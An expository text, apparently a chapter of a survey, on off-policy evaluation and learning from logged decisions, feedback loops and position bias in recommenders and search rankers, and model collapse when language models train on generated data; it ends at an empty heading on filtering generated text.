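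In simulations with 10,000 records, the mean squared error of plain reweighting grew more than 300-fold as the number of actions rose from 10 to 5,000. With 5,000 actions, its error was about 12 times that of the feature-based method. Saito and Joachims also found that leaving out some relevant features can reduce the feature-based method's error. When 20 features affected the reward, the error was smallest with four of them missing, because the reduction in variance outweighed the bias. On the ZOZOTOWN data, the method beat plain reweighting in about 80 per cent of runs when the features were selected automatically, but did about as well as plain reweighting when it used all the features.

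Someone still has to supply the features that describe each action. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from inside an outcome model trained on the log, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Chandak and colleagues object that one embedding per action may not be enough, since a dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another. Their method learns a separate embedding for each combination of case and action, and its training penalises both the likely bias and the likely variance of the final estimate. With 10,000 ZOZOTOWN records, it had a smaller error than plain reweighting in more than 75 per cent of runs. Learned embeddings remove the need for expert descriptions, but the log must contain enough data to show which actions are alike. It contains the least data about actions that the logging policy rarely took.

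### Learning a new policy from the log

Engineers often want to use the log to find a better policy as well as to evaluate one. They can search for the policy with the highest estimated value, but the search favours overestimates. Suppose 100 stories all have a true click rate of 5 per cent and the log records 400 displays of each. The standard error for each story is about 1.1 points, so the highest observed click rate will be around 7.7 per cent, but a policy that always shows that story will still get a click rate of 5 per cent.

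Uneven data make this worse. For a story with only 40 views, the standard error is 3.4 points, so the search tends to pick rarely shown stories, for which there is the least evidence. Propensity overfitting, described in the previous section, is an extreme case. Evaluating the winner on a separate part of the log would reveal the true 5 per cent, as long as the engineers don't then use that part to choose again.

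Better estimates reduce the problem. In Dudík and colleagues' classification tests, classifiers trained on doubly robust estimates were more accurate on every dataset than those trained on reweighted estimates.

Another remedy is to choose by a lower confidence bound. Suppose story A has an estimated click rate of 5 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 points, and story B has 6 per cent with a standard error of 2. Subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 4.0 for A and 2.1 for B, so the site shows A. An upper confidence bound would favour B, which suits a site that is still exploring, because showing uncertain options yields data about them. A site that must commit to a policy without further data has reason to avoid uncertain options, although it may never find out that B was better.

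Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, applies this idea to search results. A new ranking policy counts as safe if it performs at least as well as the current one. Optimising a lower bound on performance gives a probabilistic guarantee of safety, which is most useful when click data is scarce. But the guarantee depends on a model of how users click and fails if they behave differently, so Gupta also develops a method whose guarantee needs no assumptions about user behaviour. Safety here covers only the measured outcome, such as clicks, so a safe policy could still harm users in other ways.

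### Actions missing from the log

A standard method for learning from logs will never choose an action introduced after the log ended. In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) give the example of video thumbnails. A new thumbnail may combine elements that have each appeared before, such as a child and a large title.

Suppose a picture of a man gets a 4 per cent click rate with a small title and 6 per cent with a large one, while a picture of a child gets 7 per cent with a small title. If the effects add up, the picture of the child will get 9 per cent with a large title. If the large title covers the child's face, the true rate might be 2 per cent. Kishimoto and colleagues relax the assumption that effects add up by letting a chosen group of features interact freely, but the log must then contain every combination within that group.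 They blend the result with a doubly robust estimate, which is more reliable for existing actions.

They tested the blend on data from a Chinese video app in which nearly all of 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so almost every outcome was known. It performed about as well overall as doubly robust learning and also found good new actions, which doubly robust learning never selected. Its weakness is choosing how much weight to give each part. The researchers suggest setting the weights with reweighting or doubly robust estimates on held-out records, but those records contain no outcomes for new actions either.

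Logs from elsewhere can also help. A hospital that has never used a treatment might borrow records from hospitals that have. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) presents an estimator that pools records from similar places and uses an outcome model to adjust for the differences between them. The estimator is unbiased if the model gets those differences right for every case and action, even if its predictions are all too high by the same amount. The researchers say they don't expect this condition to hold exactly.

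The experiment simulated ten places by drawing different mixes of users from the same video app. With one record per action in the target place, the best competing method had almost seven times the mean squared error of the proposed method. The test was favourable to the proposed method because a given user responded to a video in the same way in every simulated place. Two hospitals may get different results from the same treatment for similar patients, and a hospital that has never used the treatment has no records that would show this.

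### Hidden reasons for the logged decisions

The doubly robust estimator does not protect against unobserved confounders. The loan officer in the earlier example approved 500 of 1,000 applicants with identical records, and 50 of those 500 defaulted. The estimator's two parts, an outcome model and reweighting, both give a default rate of 10 per cent for all 1,000 applicants, but the true rate is 20 per cent.

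A sensitivity analysis asks how strong the hidden reasons would have to be to change the conclusion. One common version assumes that they changed each applicant's odds of approval by at most a factor of Γ, compared with the odds implied by the record. If π₀ is the propensity based on the record, the correct weight for an approved borrower lies between

1 + (1/π₀ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/π₀ − 1).

Here π₀ is one half, so a Γ of 2 allows weights from 1.5 to 3 instead of exactly 2. The weights must still add up to 1,000, the number of applicants. The estimated default rate is highest, at 15 per cent, if each of the 50 defaulters counts as three people, and lowest, at 7.5 per cent, if each counts as 1.5. A Γ of 3 widens the range to between 6.7 and 20 per cent, which just includes the true rate.

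This differs from the earlier calculation by Mansouri, which limited how far the odds of the outcome could differ between hidden and observed cases. A limit on the odds of approval is often easier to judge, because analysts can compare it with the influence of a recorded factor. Suppose the lender breaks even at a default rate of one in six, as in the exploration example. Approving everyone looks profitable at a default rate of 10 per cent, and remains so for any Γ up to about 2.3. In another earlier example, having a steady job raised an applicant's odds of approval from 1, the average, to 4. A hidden reason that mattered as much to the officer as a steady job could therefore turn the expected profit into a loss, if it was also closely related to repayment.

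Records from several officers could narrow the range further if the lender had assigned applications to them at random. Unrecorded reasons also make it harder to use data from another lender or hospital, where both the population and those reasons may differ. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies policy learning when populations differ and some reasons for decisions are unrecorded.

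### Decisions that affect later ones

Every estimate so far adds up the values of separate decisions. That total can be wrong for the whole system even if each value is exactly right. *Off-Policy Learning with Limited Supply* (Tanaka, Narita and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three customers and one coupon of each type. The table gives the company's expected reward from each pairing of customer and coupon.

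| Customer | 30% off | 50% off | 70% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 250 | 200 |
| Second | 100 | 280 | 120 |
| Third | 60 | 100 | 70 |

The 50 per cent coupon is best for all three customers. A policy that gives it to them all has an estimated value of 630, but only one such coupon exists. If each customer gets the best coupon left when they arrive, the total averages 420 over all orders of arrival. The best allocation earns 540 by giving the 70 per cent coupon to the first customer and saving the 50 per cent coupon for the second.

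Tanaka and colleagues reach that allocation by subtracting each coupon's average reward across customers before choosing. The averages are 80, 210 and 130, so the first customer's scores are 0, 40 and 70, and that customer gets the 70 per cent coupon. Each of the other customers also gets the right coupon, whatever the order of arrival. The company needs no data beyond the original log, but it must know which coupons will run out.

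Changes in people's behaviour are harder to handle, because the log may contain no trace of them. The news site's estimate of a 6 per cent click rate used data from visitors who aren't fans, who saw the sports story on only one visit in ten. If they saw it on every visit, some might stop coming. Suppose a fifth of these non-fans leave. The site then gets 9,000 visits instead of 10,000, and 580 clicks instead of the expected 600. The click rate rises to 6.4 per cent, so the policy looks better than predicted on that measure, even though the site has lost readers and clicks.

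A live test can miss these effects too. If a company tries a coupon policy on 1 per cent of its customers, those customers will not exhaust the supply, and competitors are unlikely to notice. Randomising each visit separately, as in the Bing study, also misses slower effects on users. The company could instead use the new policy for everyone in some cities, each with its own supply of coupons, and keep the old policy in others. But a test in ten cities has only ten independent units, even if millions of customers live there, so it can detect only large effects.

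## Recommenders and search engines that learn from their own rankings

In the off-policy examples, a news site chose one story at a time and recorded the probability of each choice. Search engines and recommenders usually show a ranked list, and they learn from clicks on lists that earlier versions of the system ranked. Even a perfect record of those lists does not show whether the user looked at each item.

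Suppose an online bookshop lists ten books for each visitor. Exposure bias arises because visitors can respond only to those ten, so a poetry collection left off the list gets no clicks from someone who would have loved it. Position bias arises because visitors look at the top of the list more than the bottom. The same book therefore gets more clicks in first place than in eighth, just as Google's first result lost clicks when the browser experiment described earlier moved it down. Popularity bias is a fault in the recommendations themselves, in which the shop shows bestsellers to more people than would like them. This often happens because early sales led the shop to display those books more and so collect more data on them.

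These biases reinforce one another but can occur separately. If the shop showed ten random books in random order, it would have no popularity bias and the missing responses would follow no pattern, but visitors would still click most on the books at the top.

### How a recommender narrows what it learns

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe two film fans, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, a recommender first shows both of them a drama. Both rate it highly, so the system keeps showing them dramas, which they also rate highly. It ends up treating the two as having the same tastes. This mistake doesn't show up in the system's accuracy on the ratings it collects, because its predictions about dramas are all correct.

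Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with 100 users and ten new items in each round. Each item had a fixed value to each user, who could judge nearly all of that value before using it. In each round, the simulation multiplied the apparent value of each unused item by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's rank in the recommendations, and the user picked the item with the highest result. The tenth-ranked item therefore had to seem more than six times as valuable as the top-ranked item to be picked over it.

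They compared four common methods. One recommended the most popular items, one matched items' attributes to users' profiles (content filtering), and one recommended what a user's friends had chosen. The fourth was matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts interest from how well the lists match. The benchmarks were a random order and an ideal system with access to every item's true value.

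The researchers measured how alike users' behaviour became by dividing the number of items that two users had both chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people have each chosen 50 items and have 20 in common, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes overlap even under ideal recommendations, so the researchers counted only overlap beyond that level as a fault.

When the systems trained only once, the overlap between users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When the systems retrained after each of 90 rounds, all four methods pushed the overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without making the recommendations more useful. Users who got the least value tended to have the most excess overlap with the person the system considered most like them. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users about equally alike, but matrix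 factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

The steep penalty for a low rank gives these simulated recommenders a lot of influence over users, although Chaney and colleagues report that their results held with other penalties. A more serious problem is that comparison with the ideal cannot isolate the effect of the feedback loop, because a recommender can make users too alike for other reasons. For example, matrix factorisation can do so by simplifying everyone's tastes.

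Krauth and colleagues isolated the effect of the feedback loop by training a second copy of each recommender on ratings of randomly chosen items. In a simulation built from real film ratings, the system that learned from its own recommendations made users more alike than the copy did. In a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulated community, the copy made users more alike, even though it had no feedback loop. The loop consistently made predictions less accurate, but it did not always make users more alike.

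### Reweighting the ratings

Krauth and colleagues also developed a correction that gives less weight to ratings the system was likely to collect. Plain reweighting fails if a recommender never shows the same film to the same person twice, because the probability of a repeat is zero. The correction therefore reuses the earlier rating, on the assumption that the person's taste has not changed. In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation at each step and there are M possible pairings of a user and an item. At step t, a rating collected at step s gets the weight

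W = M/(M − s) · [t − s + (M − t)/(M − s + 1) · 1/p],

where p is the probability the system gave to that recommendation when it made it. If the system always chose at random from the remaining pairings, every weight would equal M. With 100 pairings and 50 steps so far, a rating from step 21 counts 0.45 times as much as it would under random choice if p was 10 per cent, and 8.3 times as much if p was 0.1 per cent.

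They tested the correction in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, training on 20 ratings per user and testing on another 20 for randomly chosen items. The mean squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction, and 1.82 with theirs. Reducing the weight of popular items only lowered it to 1.99. Popularity is a poor measure of how much exposure the recommender gave an item, since some items are popular because people like them.

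### Misreading tastes and changing them

Both studies assume that people's tastes stay fixed, so the loop can only distort the system's estimates of those tastes. A recommender might also change the tastes themselves. Suppose a viewer likes football and cooking equally, and a video site shows her only football for a year. If her tastes are fixed, she will still click on cooking videos as readily as before, so a little exploration will correct the site's error. If the year of football has dulled her interest in cooking, she will skip those videos, and exploration will correctly measure a lack of interest that the site caused. Until the site shows her a cooking video, its log is the same in both cases.

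Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled changing tastes. A user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each time the system shows the item, her interest rises by δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't. The expected change is

δ · [2 · P(click) − 1],

which is positive when she is more likely than not to click. If δ is 0.01, a person who starts with a 73 per cent chance of clicking has about a 91 per cent chance after 200 showings, on the average path. Someone who starts at 27 per cent falls to about 9.

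The paper calls a user's interest in an item strongly degenerate if its distance from its starting value grows without limit. It proves that this happens if each change in interest is limited in size and interest keeps drifting up once it is high enough and down once it is low enough. Random recommendations slow this down but do not prevent it if the system keeps showing the item.

In the main simulation, a system showed one user five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. δ varied between items and was sometimes negative, so that a click reduced interest. Every system except a random recommender soon concentrated on the five items that reinforced interest most. More accurate predictions made the problem worse. A system with exact information about the user's current interests changed them faster than Thompson sampling or an upper confidence bound rule, which had to estimate them.

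Exploring with a little random noise sped up the change in the fully informed system, because it helped the system find items that reinforced interest more strongly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change. Adding new items also slowed it, because the system did not have to keep showing the same ones. The upper confidence bound rule needed new items at a lower rate than Thompson sampling did, because it always tried unseen items first.

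These results depend on how people react to repetition. In a simpler version of the model, interest follows

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b.

If k is positive, interest usually grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, which is 1 when k is −0.1 and b is 0.1. A person who tires of what she has seen too often could therefore use the same recommender without developing extreme tastes. The model shows what would follow from repeated reinforcement, but Jiang and colleagues had no measurements of how real users' interests change, and they acknowledge that these are hard to get because nobody observes interests directly.

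*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) attempts to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before a company deploys it. Its method learns from data how preferences evolve, simulates them under a proposed recommender, and penalises the recommender during training for causing unwanted shifts. Since tastes change anyway, someone has to decide which shifts are acceptable. The paper compares users' simulated preferences with benchmarks such as their starting preferences and those they would develop under random recommendations.

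In simulations, the penalty kept systems significantly closer to these benchmarks, whether they were optimised for only the next response or over a longer horizon. But the method relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and that assumption may be wrong even when the predictions of behaviour are correct. The benchmarks are also open to dispute, since a recommender that helps someone discover jazz moves her away from her starting tastes in a way she may welcome.

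### Evidence from real platforms

Field studies have produced less consistent results than the simulations. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nguyen and others of the film recommendation site MovieLens. The films the site recommended and the films users engaged with both became less diverse over time. A feedback loop would produce this, but people might also settle into narrower habits without a recommender.

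In a 2015 study of Facebook, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic measured the effect of users' own choices separately from that of the ranking algorithm, and found that users' choices played the larger role in creating political echo chambers. Suppose that 40 per cent of the posts by a person's friends express opposing views. Ranking might reduce this to 36 per cent of the posts she sees, and her choice of what to click might reduce it further, to 24 per cent of the posts she reads. Her own choices would then account for 12 of the 16 percentage points lost.

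This is good evidence against blaming the algorithm for all the narrowing. Over several rounds, however, the user's choices are harder to separate from the algorithm's effects. A user's clicks today affect tomorrow's ranking, and what she saw last year may have influenced today's clicks. A calculation for a single period attributes the first effect to the algorithm and the second to the user, although both are part of the feedback loop.

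Research on news is also divided. Flaxman, Goel and Rao found in 2016 that online services were associated with greater political polarisation between users, but also with more exposure to opinions from the side they liked less. Jiang and colleagues cite three other studies, from 2016 and 2018, that found evidence against echo chambers in online news. These findings may not apply to current video feeds, where the system picks the next clip and the viewer mainly decides whether to keep watching. The short-video experiments described earlier showed that exploration helped new videos find an audience, but did not measure whether the platform changed viewers' tastes.

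Feedback loops can also distort research on recommenders. Chaney and colleagues warn that data collected under one algorithm favour similar algorithms in later tests. For example, researchers often compare recommendation methods using public data from MovieLens, which recommends films based on the behaviour of similar users. Methods that work the same way are likely to do well on these data.

### Correcting clicks for position

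Much of the work on correcting clicks uses the position-based model, in which a user clicks on an item only if she examines it and finds it relevant. For a query q, an item d and a rank k,

P(click | q, d, k) = eₖ · ρ(q, d),

where eₖ is the chance that she examines rank k and ρ(q, d) is the chance that she finds the item relevant. Dividing an item's click rate by eₖ therefore gives its relevance.

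Suppose item A appears 100 times at rank 1 and gets 20 clicks, while item B appears 100 times at rank 3 and gets 8. A system trained on raw clicks would keep A above B. But if users always look at rank 1 and look at rank 3 only a quarter of the time, only about 25 users looked at B. The click rates among users who looked are 20 per cent for A and 32 per cent for B, so B should move up.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for position bias by weighting each click by the inverse of the probability that the user examined the result. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential version, and its experimental design became the field's standard. Researchers take search results that experts have rated for relevance, simulate clicks with a known position bias, and check whether a model trained on the clicks recovers a good ranking. Many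 corrections do well in these tests, where the simulated users behave largely as the method assumes.

As Gupta notes, the weights make estimates unstable when data are limited. With 100 showings each, the standard error is 4 percentage points for A and about 11 for B, so the 12-point difference could easily be due to chance. Each item would need about 360 showings for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Capping the weights reduces the instability, but it undercorrects items near the bottom of the page.

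The correction also cannot help an item that never appears, since nobody can examine it. And users may click on the top result because they trust the search engine to put the best one first. If five of A's 20 clicks came from such trust, dividing by the chance of examination would still count those five in the estimate.

### Estimating how often people look

A search engine sets the propensities of its own random choices, but it has to estimate the chance that a user examines the result at a given rank. The most direct way is to shuffle some results at random. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a paper on ranking advertisements, describes shuffling 1 per cent of displays, though its experiments only simulate this. Shuffling makes the items at every rank equally relevant on average, so if 12 per cent of shuffled items at rank 1 get clicks and 3 per cent of those at rank 3 do, users examine rank 3 a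 quarter as often as rank 1.

Instead of shuffling results, a company can use intervention harvesting, which looks for items that have already appeared at different ranks for the same query, perhaps because the company was testing two ranking systems. If the same page gets 20 clicks per 100 showings at rank 1 and 5 per 100 at rank 3, the ratio of click rates is again a quarter. This comparison is less reliable than a random shuffle because whatever moved the page may also have affected its relevance. For example, a news story might rise to the top on the day more people want to read it.

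Another approach estimates examination and relevance together. A click implies that the user examined the item, but the lack of a click is ambiguous. Given current estimates of e and ρ, the chance that an unclicked item was relevant to the user is

ρ(1 − e) / (1 − ρe).

For B at rank 3, this is 0.32 × 0.75 / 0.92, or 26 per cent. It is zero at rank 1, which users always examine in this example. The method, expectation-maximisation, fills in these probabilities, refits the estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

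Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, point out that many combinations of examination rate and relevance can explain the same clicks. Suppose A has only ever appeared at rank 1 and B only at rank 3. The data fit the earlier explanation, in which users examine rank 3 a quarter as often as rank 1 and B's relevance is 32 per cent, but they fit equally well if users examine rank 3 four fifths as often and B's relevance is 10 per cent. B should move up in the first case and stay below A in the second, and more clicks collected with A and B at these ranks would not show which case is true.

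Their model produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single number. They warn that this is a heuristic, because in theory the training method can shrink the range to a single value even when the data leave the answer uncertain.

Examination rates also differ between people. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) notes that users differ in their queries and devices. If people mostly search for restaurants on phones and look at only the first two results, an average rate for all searches will undercorrect the clicks on lower-ranked restaurants. The paper proposes weights that account for the user and even out how much examination each document gets across all searches for a query, not within each session. A more straightforward remedy would be to estimate separate examination rates for each user.

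### Ratings and recommended videos

Star ratings are also subject to selection bias, because people choose what to watch and rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users are horror fans. Half of them rate a new horror film, giving it an average of 4.5 stars. Only 5 per cent of the other 800 rate it, giving it an average of 2 stars. The 140 ratings average 3.8 stars, but if all 1,000 users had rated the film, the average would have been 2.5. Counting each fan's rating twice and each other user's rating 20 times gives the correct average.

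Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), use this kind of weighting to correct for users choosing what to rate. The weights work only if the people who rate the film resemble the rest of their group. Chaney and colleagues add that on sites that learn from clicks or views, the goal is instead to predict users' choices. An analyst there should correct for the recommender's influence on those choices, but not for the choices themselves.

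In 2019, Chen and others described how YouTube makes this kind of correction. The system learns by raising the probability of recommendations that led to a high reward. Without a correction, it also favours recommendations that the logging policy made often, because they appear more often in the data. The system therefore multiplies each recorded recommendation's influence on training by the ratio used in off-policy evaluation, which is the recommendation's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

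*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of this problem that used ten videos worth 1 to 10 points. The logging policy showed the worst video most often and the best one least often, earning 4 points on average. Training without correcting for this imbalance made each video's new probability proportional to its reward times its old probability. The middle videos then appeared most often, the best video appeared no more often than the worst, and the average rose to only 5.5 points. With the correction, the system learned to choose the best video and earned 10 points.

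YouTube shows several recommendations at once, so it needs more than one good video. In another simulation, two videos were worth 10 and 9 points and the rest were worth 1. The standard correction put almost all the probability on the best video, while a version designed to show two videos gave the best about 60 per cent and the runner-up about 40. The survey also describes a live test in which the standard correction changed which videos the system recommended. The system improved with each correction engineers added, but each improvement was measured against the previous version, so the gains cannot simply be added together.

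Reweighting is harder when the reward depends on a whole viewing session. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies the ratios for successive recommendations, using an estimate of the logging policy. These products can vary widely, as in the earlier example of 20 school exercises, and any error in the estimated propensities affects every ratio.

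### The test on Baidu's searches

In 2022 researchers released a dataset of searches from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. It contains more than 1.2 billion sessions with clicks, along with 397,572 results that experts rated for relevance. They tried four corrections for click bias, and none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found reasons to doubt that first test. It had used position-bias values from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data. More than 20 per cent of the documents were placeholders, and all the models ranked the rated results worse than a random order would. They removed the placeholders and used four methods, including intervention harvesting and expectation-maximisation, to estimate how often users looked at each position. The four sets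 of estimates were broadly similar, with users looking at the top results far more often than at the lower ones.

The researchers then trained small ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions. Corrections improved the ranking slightly at best, and some made it worse. They also trained six language models from scratch on a larger part of the data. The table gives these models' discounted cumulative gain, which is the sum of the experts' ratings of the top ten results, with less weight on lower positions. A random order scores about 6.69.

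| Correction | Trained on each result separately | Trained by comparing results on a page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Dividing by the chance of examination | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Estimating examination and relevance together | 7.46 | 7.80 |

Comparing results within a page helped much more than correcting for position, and the best model didn't correct for position at all. The comparison included only one model of each type, with default settings, so some of the differences may be due to tuning or chance.

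The corrections consistently improved predictions of which results users would click. This suggests that they captured real position bias, but that better click predictions did not lead to rankings the experts preferred. Even a standard formula that only scores how well a page's words match the query did better on the experts' ratings than the models trained on clicks.

Hager and colleagues discuss several explanations. Experts may disagree with users, who have particular needs and may search several times before finding what they want. The training data included only the ten results that users saw, while the experts also rated documents from much further down Baidu's list. Only 13 per cent of the queries that experts rated appeared in the training data. These differences make the test a poor measure of whether corrections help users find what they want, but the test is still strong evidence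 that success in simulations does not guarantee better rankings on a real search engine.

*RewardRank* (2025) later reported a score of 8.42 on Baidu's data, compared with 8.23 for the best earlier result it cites, which used no position correction. RewardRank learned from whether a page of results received any click. It scored about the same as the best language model in the table, although the two used different inputs. The later result is therefore an improvement in ranking, but it is little evidence that dividing clicks by examination rates helps.

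*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that developers often tune a model by testing it on raw clicks, which can favour a model that reproduces the old ranking's bias. It proposes removing the estimated effect of position from the test clicks as well as the training clicks. That would make tuning more consistent with training, but would not correct for trust in the search engine or other influences on clicks.

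### Learning from a ranker that was already good

Several studies have found that corrections work less well when the old ranking system was better. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, examine this for two-tower models, which companies such as Airbnb and Yandex have used. One part of the model scores an item's relevance from its features x, and the other estimates the effect of its position k. The model adds the two scores and converts the total into a probability:

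P(click) = σ(bₖ + g(x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

After training, the company ranks items by g(x) alone.

Separating the two scores requires some variation in the log. If the model has a separate relevance score for each item, some items must appear at more than one rank, though not at every rank. One item seen at ranks 1 and 2 and another seen at ranks 2 and 3 are enough to compare all three ranks. If the model instead calculates relevance from features, similar items at different ranks can serve the same purpose.

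A good ranker may not provide this variation, and the paper finds another problem that can arise even when it does. Suppose the old system had data on which web pages were up to date, but the new model does not. For each query, the old system put an up-to-date page with a relevance of 40 per cent at rank 1 and an outdated one with a relevance of 20 per cent at rank 2. Users examined rank 2 half as often as rank 1, so the click rates were 40 and 10 per cent. The two pages look the same in the new model's data, so it attributes the whole difference in clicks to position and estimates that users examine rank 2 only a quarter as often as rank 1.

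The new model will then overcorrect clicks at rank 2. Another page with a 15 per cent click rate at that rank has a true relevance of 30 per cent, but the model will estimate 60 per cent and place it above a better page. The better the old system was at using information that the new model lacks, the larger this error can be.

The researchers prove that the old ranking has no such effect if the new model can represent users' true click probabilities and the data allow it to separate position from relevance. They confirmed this in simulations based on results from Bing, with a million user sessions for training. When they gave the old ranker 136 features and the new model only 100 of them, the new model misestimated the effect of position, and its error was larger when the rankings varied less. They also found that some earlier simulations had exaggerated the problem because they created a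 strong old ranker by sorting results by experts' ratings, which contain information that no model trained on the available features could fully recover.

The best remedy is to give the new model the missing information, but a company may no longer know what its old system used. The researchers therefore weight each record by one over the probability that the old system showed that item at that rank. Suppose the old system in the example had swapped the two pages in one search out of ten. Weighting makes each page count equally at both ranks, so the average click rates become 30 per cent at rank 1 and 15 per cent at rank 2. The model then correctly estimates that users examine rank 2 half as often as rank 1.

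In the simulations, this weighting reduced the old ranker's influence when the rankings contained some randomness, but errors from the missing features remained. It did not help when the old ranker had always shown the same ranking for a query.

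## Language models trained on their own text and their users' ratings

A language model can write text that is later used as training data, whereas a recommender learns from people's responses to the items it shows them. Language models, which run chatbots like ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and they generate text one token at a time. People post some of this text online, where developers gather training data for later models. Developers also use models to generate training text on purpose. Users' ratings create a separate feedback loop, because their ratings of a chatbot's replies help train its next version.

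### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality or variety when each generation of models trains on the output of earlier ones. It can happen without any language. Draw n samples from a bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², fit a new bell curve to them, draw n samples from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean x̄:

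(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right averages σ² and the second averages σ²/n, so the expected variance of the new curve is (1 − 1/n)σ². With 100 samples, it falls by 1 per cent a generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original variance. The centre also drifts, and its expected squared error by then equals the other 63 per cent of the original variance.

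A few runs that happen to keep much more variance raise that average, and in a typical run only about 13 per cent of the variance remains. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance at σ², but a typical run still loses nearly two thirds of its variance. A curve of zero width is a stable point of this retraining in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, because its samples are all identical and fitting them produces the same curve.

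*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) uses similar simple cases to study how quickly models degrade. Rare words disappear first. A word that makes up 1 per cent of a model's output has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 words. If it doesn't appear, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never use it, so no later generation can recover it.

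### Replacing data or adding to them

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in language models. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), the tails of the original distribution disappeared and the models drifted towards degenerate approximations of it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object that such studies largely assume that each generation's text replaces all earlier data. Real training sets have grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for the third. The researchers trained series of small language models on children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to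 the old ones.

The bell curve shows why keeping the data helps. The table gives the expected variance after 100 generations under three rules.

| Data for each new fit | Variance left |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest curve | 37% |
| A growing set (100, 200, 300 and so on), all from the latest curve | 95% |
| All earlier samples, including the 100 real ones, plus 100 from the latest curve | 98% |

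Under the last rule, generation k reduces the variance by a fraction of 1/(100k²), and these fractions add up to less than 1.7 per cent however long the process continues. Under the middle rule, the fraction is 1/(100k), and the fractions add up without limit, though extremely slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove, similarly, that the error of linear models stays bounded if data accumulate.

Adding generated samples can increase the error even when the error stays bounded. After 100 generations of adding samples, the data contain 9,900 generated samples and 100 real ones, and the expected squared error of the centre is about 1.6 times what the 100 real samples would give alone. This may explain part of the disagreement in the field, because papers define collapse differently. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can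 cause collapse, meaning declining performance. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines a stricter "total collapse", in which the model ends up producing a single token.

The experiments also have limits. The largest language model had 125 million parameters, and the stories used as real data were themselves generated by earlier OpenAI models. In a test on images of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

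### When generated data exaggerate a bias

Suppose 60 per cent of the cooks in human-written photo captions are women, and a captioning model has to guess the sex of cooks whose faces are hidden. If it always picks the more likely answer, it writes "woman" every time and is right in 60 per cent of cases. If its captions then make up half of the next dataset, the share of cooks described as women rises to 80 per cent. A model that writes "woman" in a random 60 per cent of cases is right only 52 per cent of the time, but it keeps the share at 60 per cent.

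In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) use the term "consistent calibration" for the property that keeps a bias stable. Roughly, a model has this property when its outputs behave like samples from its training data. In their experiments on classifying images, describing people's roles in pictures and generating text, the models that came closer to this were more stable.

Small calibration errors can build up. If each round adds h human captions and m generated ones, and the model overstates the share of women in its data by δ, the share in its output settles at

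0.60 + δ(m + h)/h.

With an error of 2 percentage points and nine generated captions for every human one, the model ends up writing "woman" 80 per cent of the time.

Chatbot developers can cause such errors by setting the model's temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.3, a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 79–21. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when generated stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

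### Filtering and checking generated text

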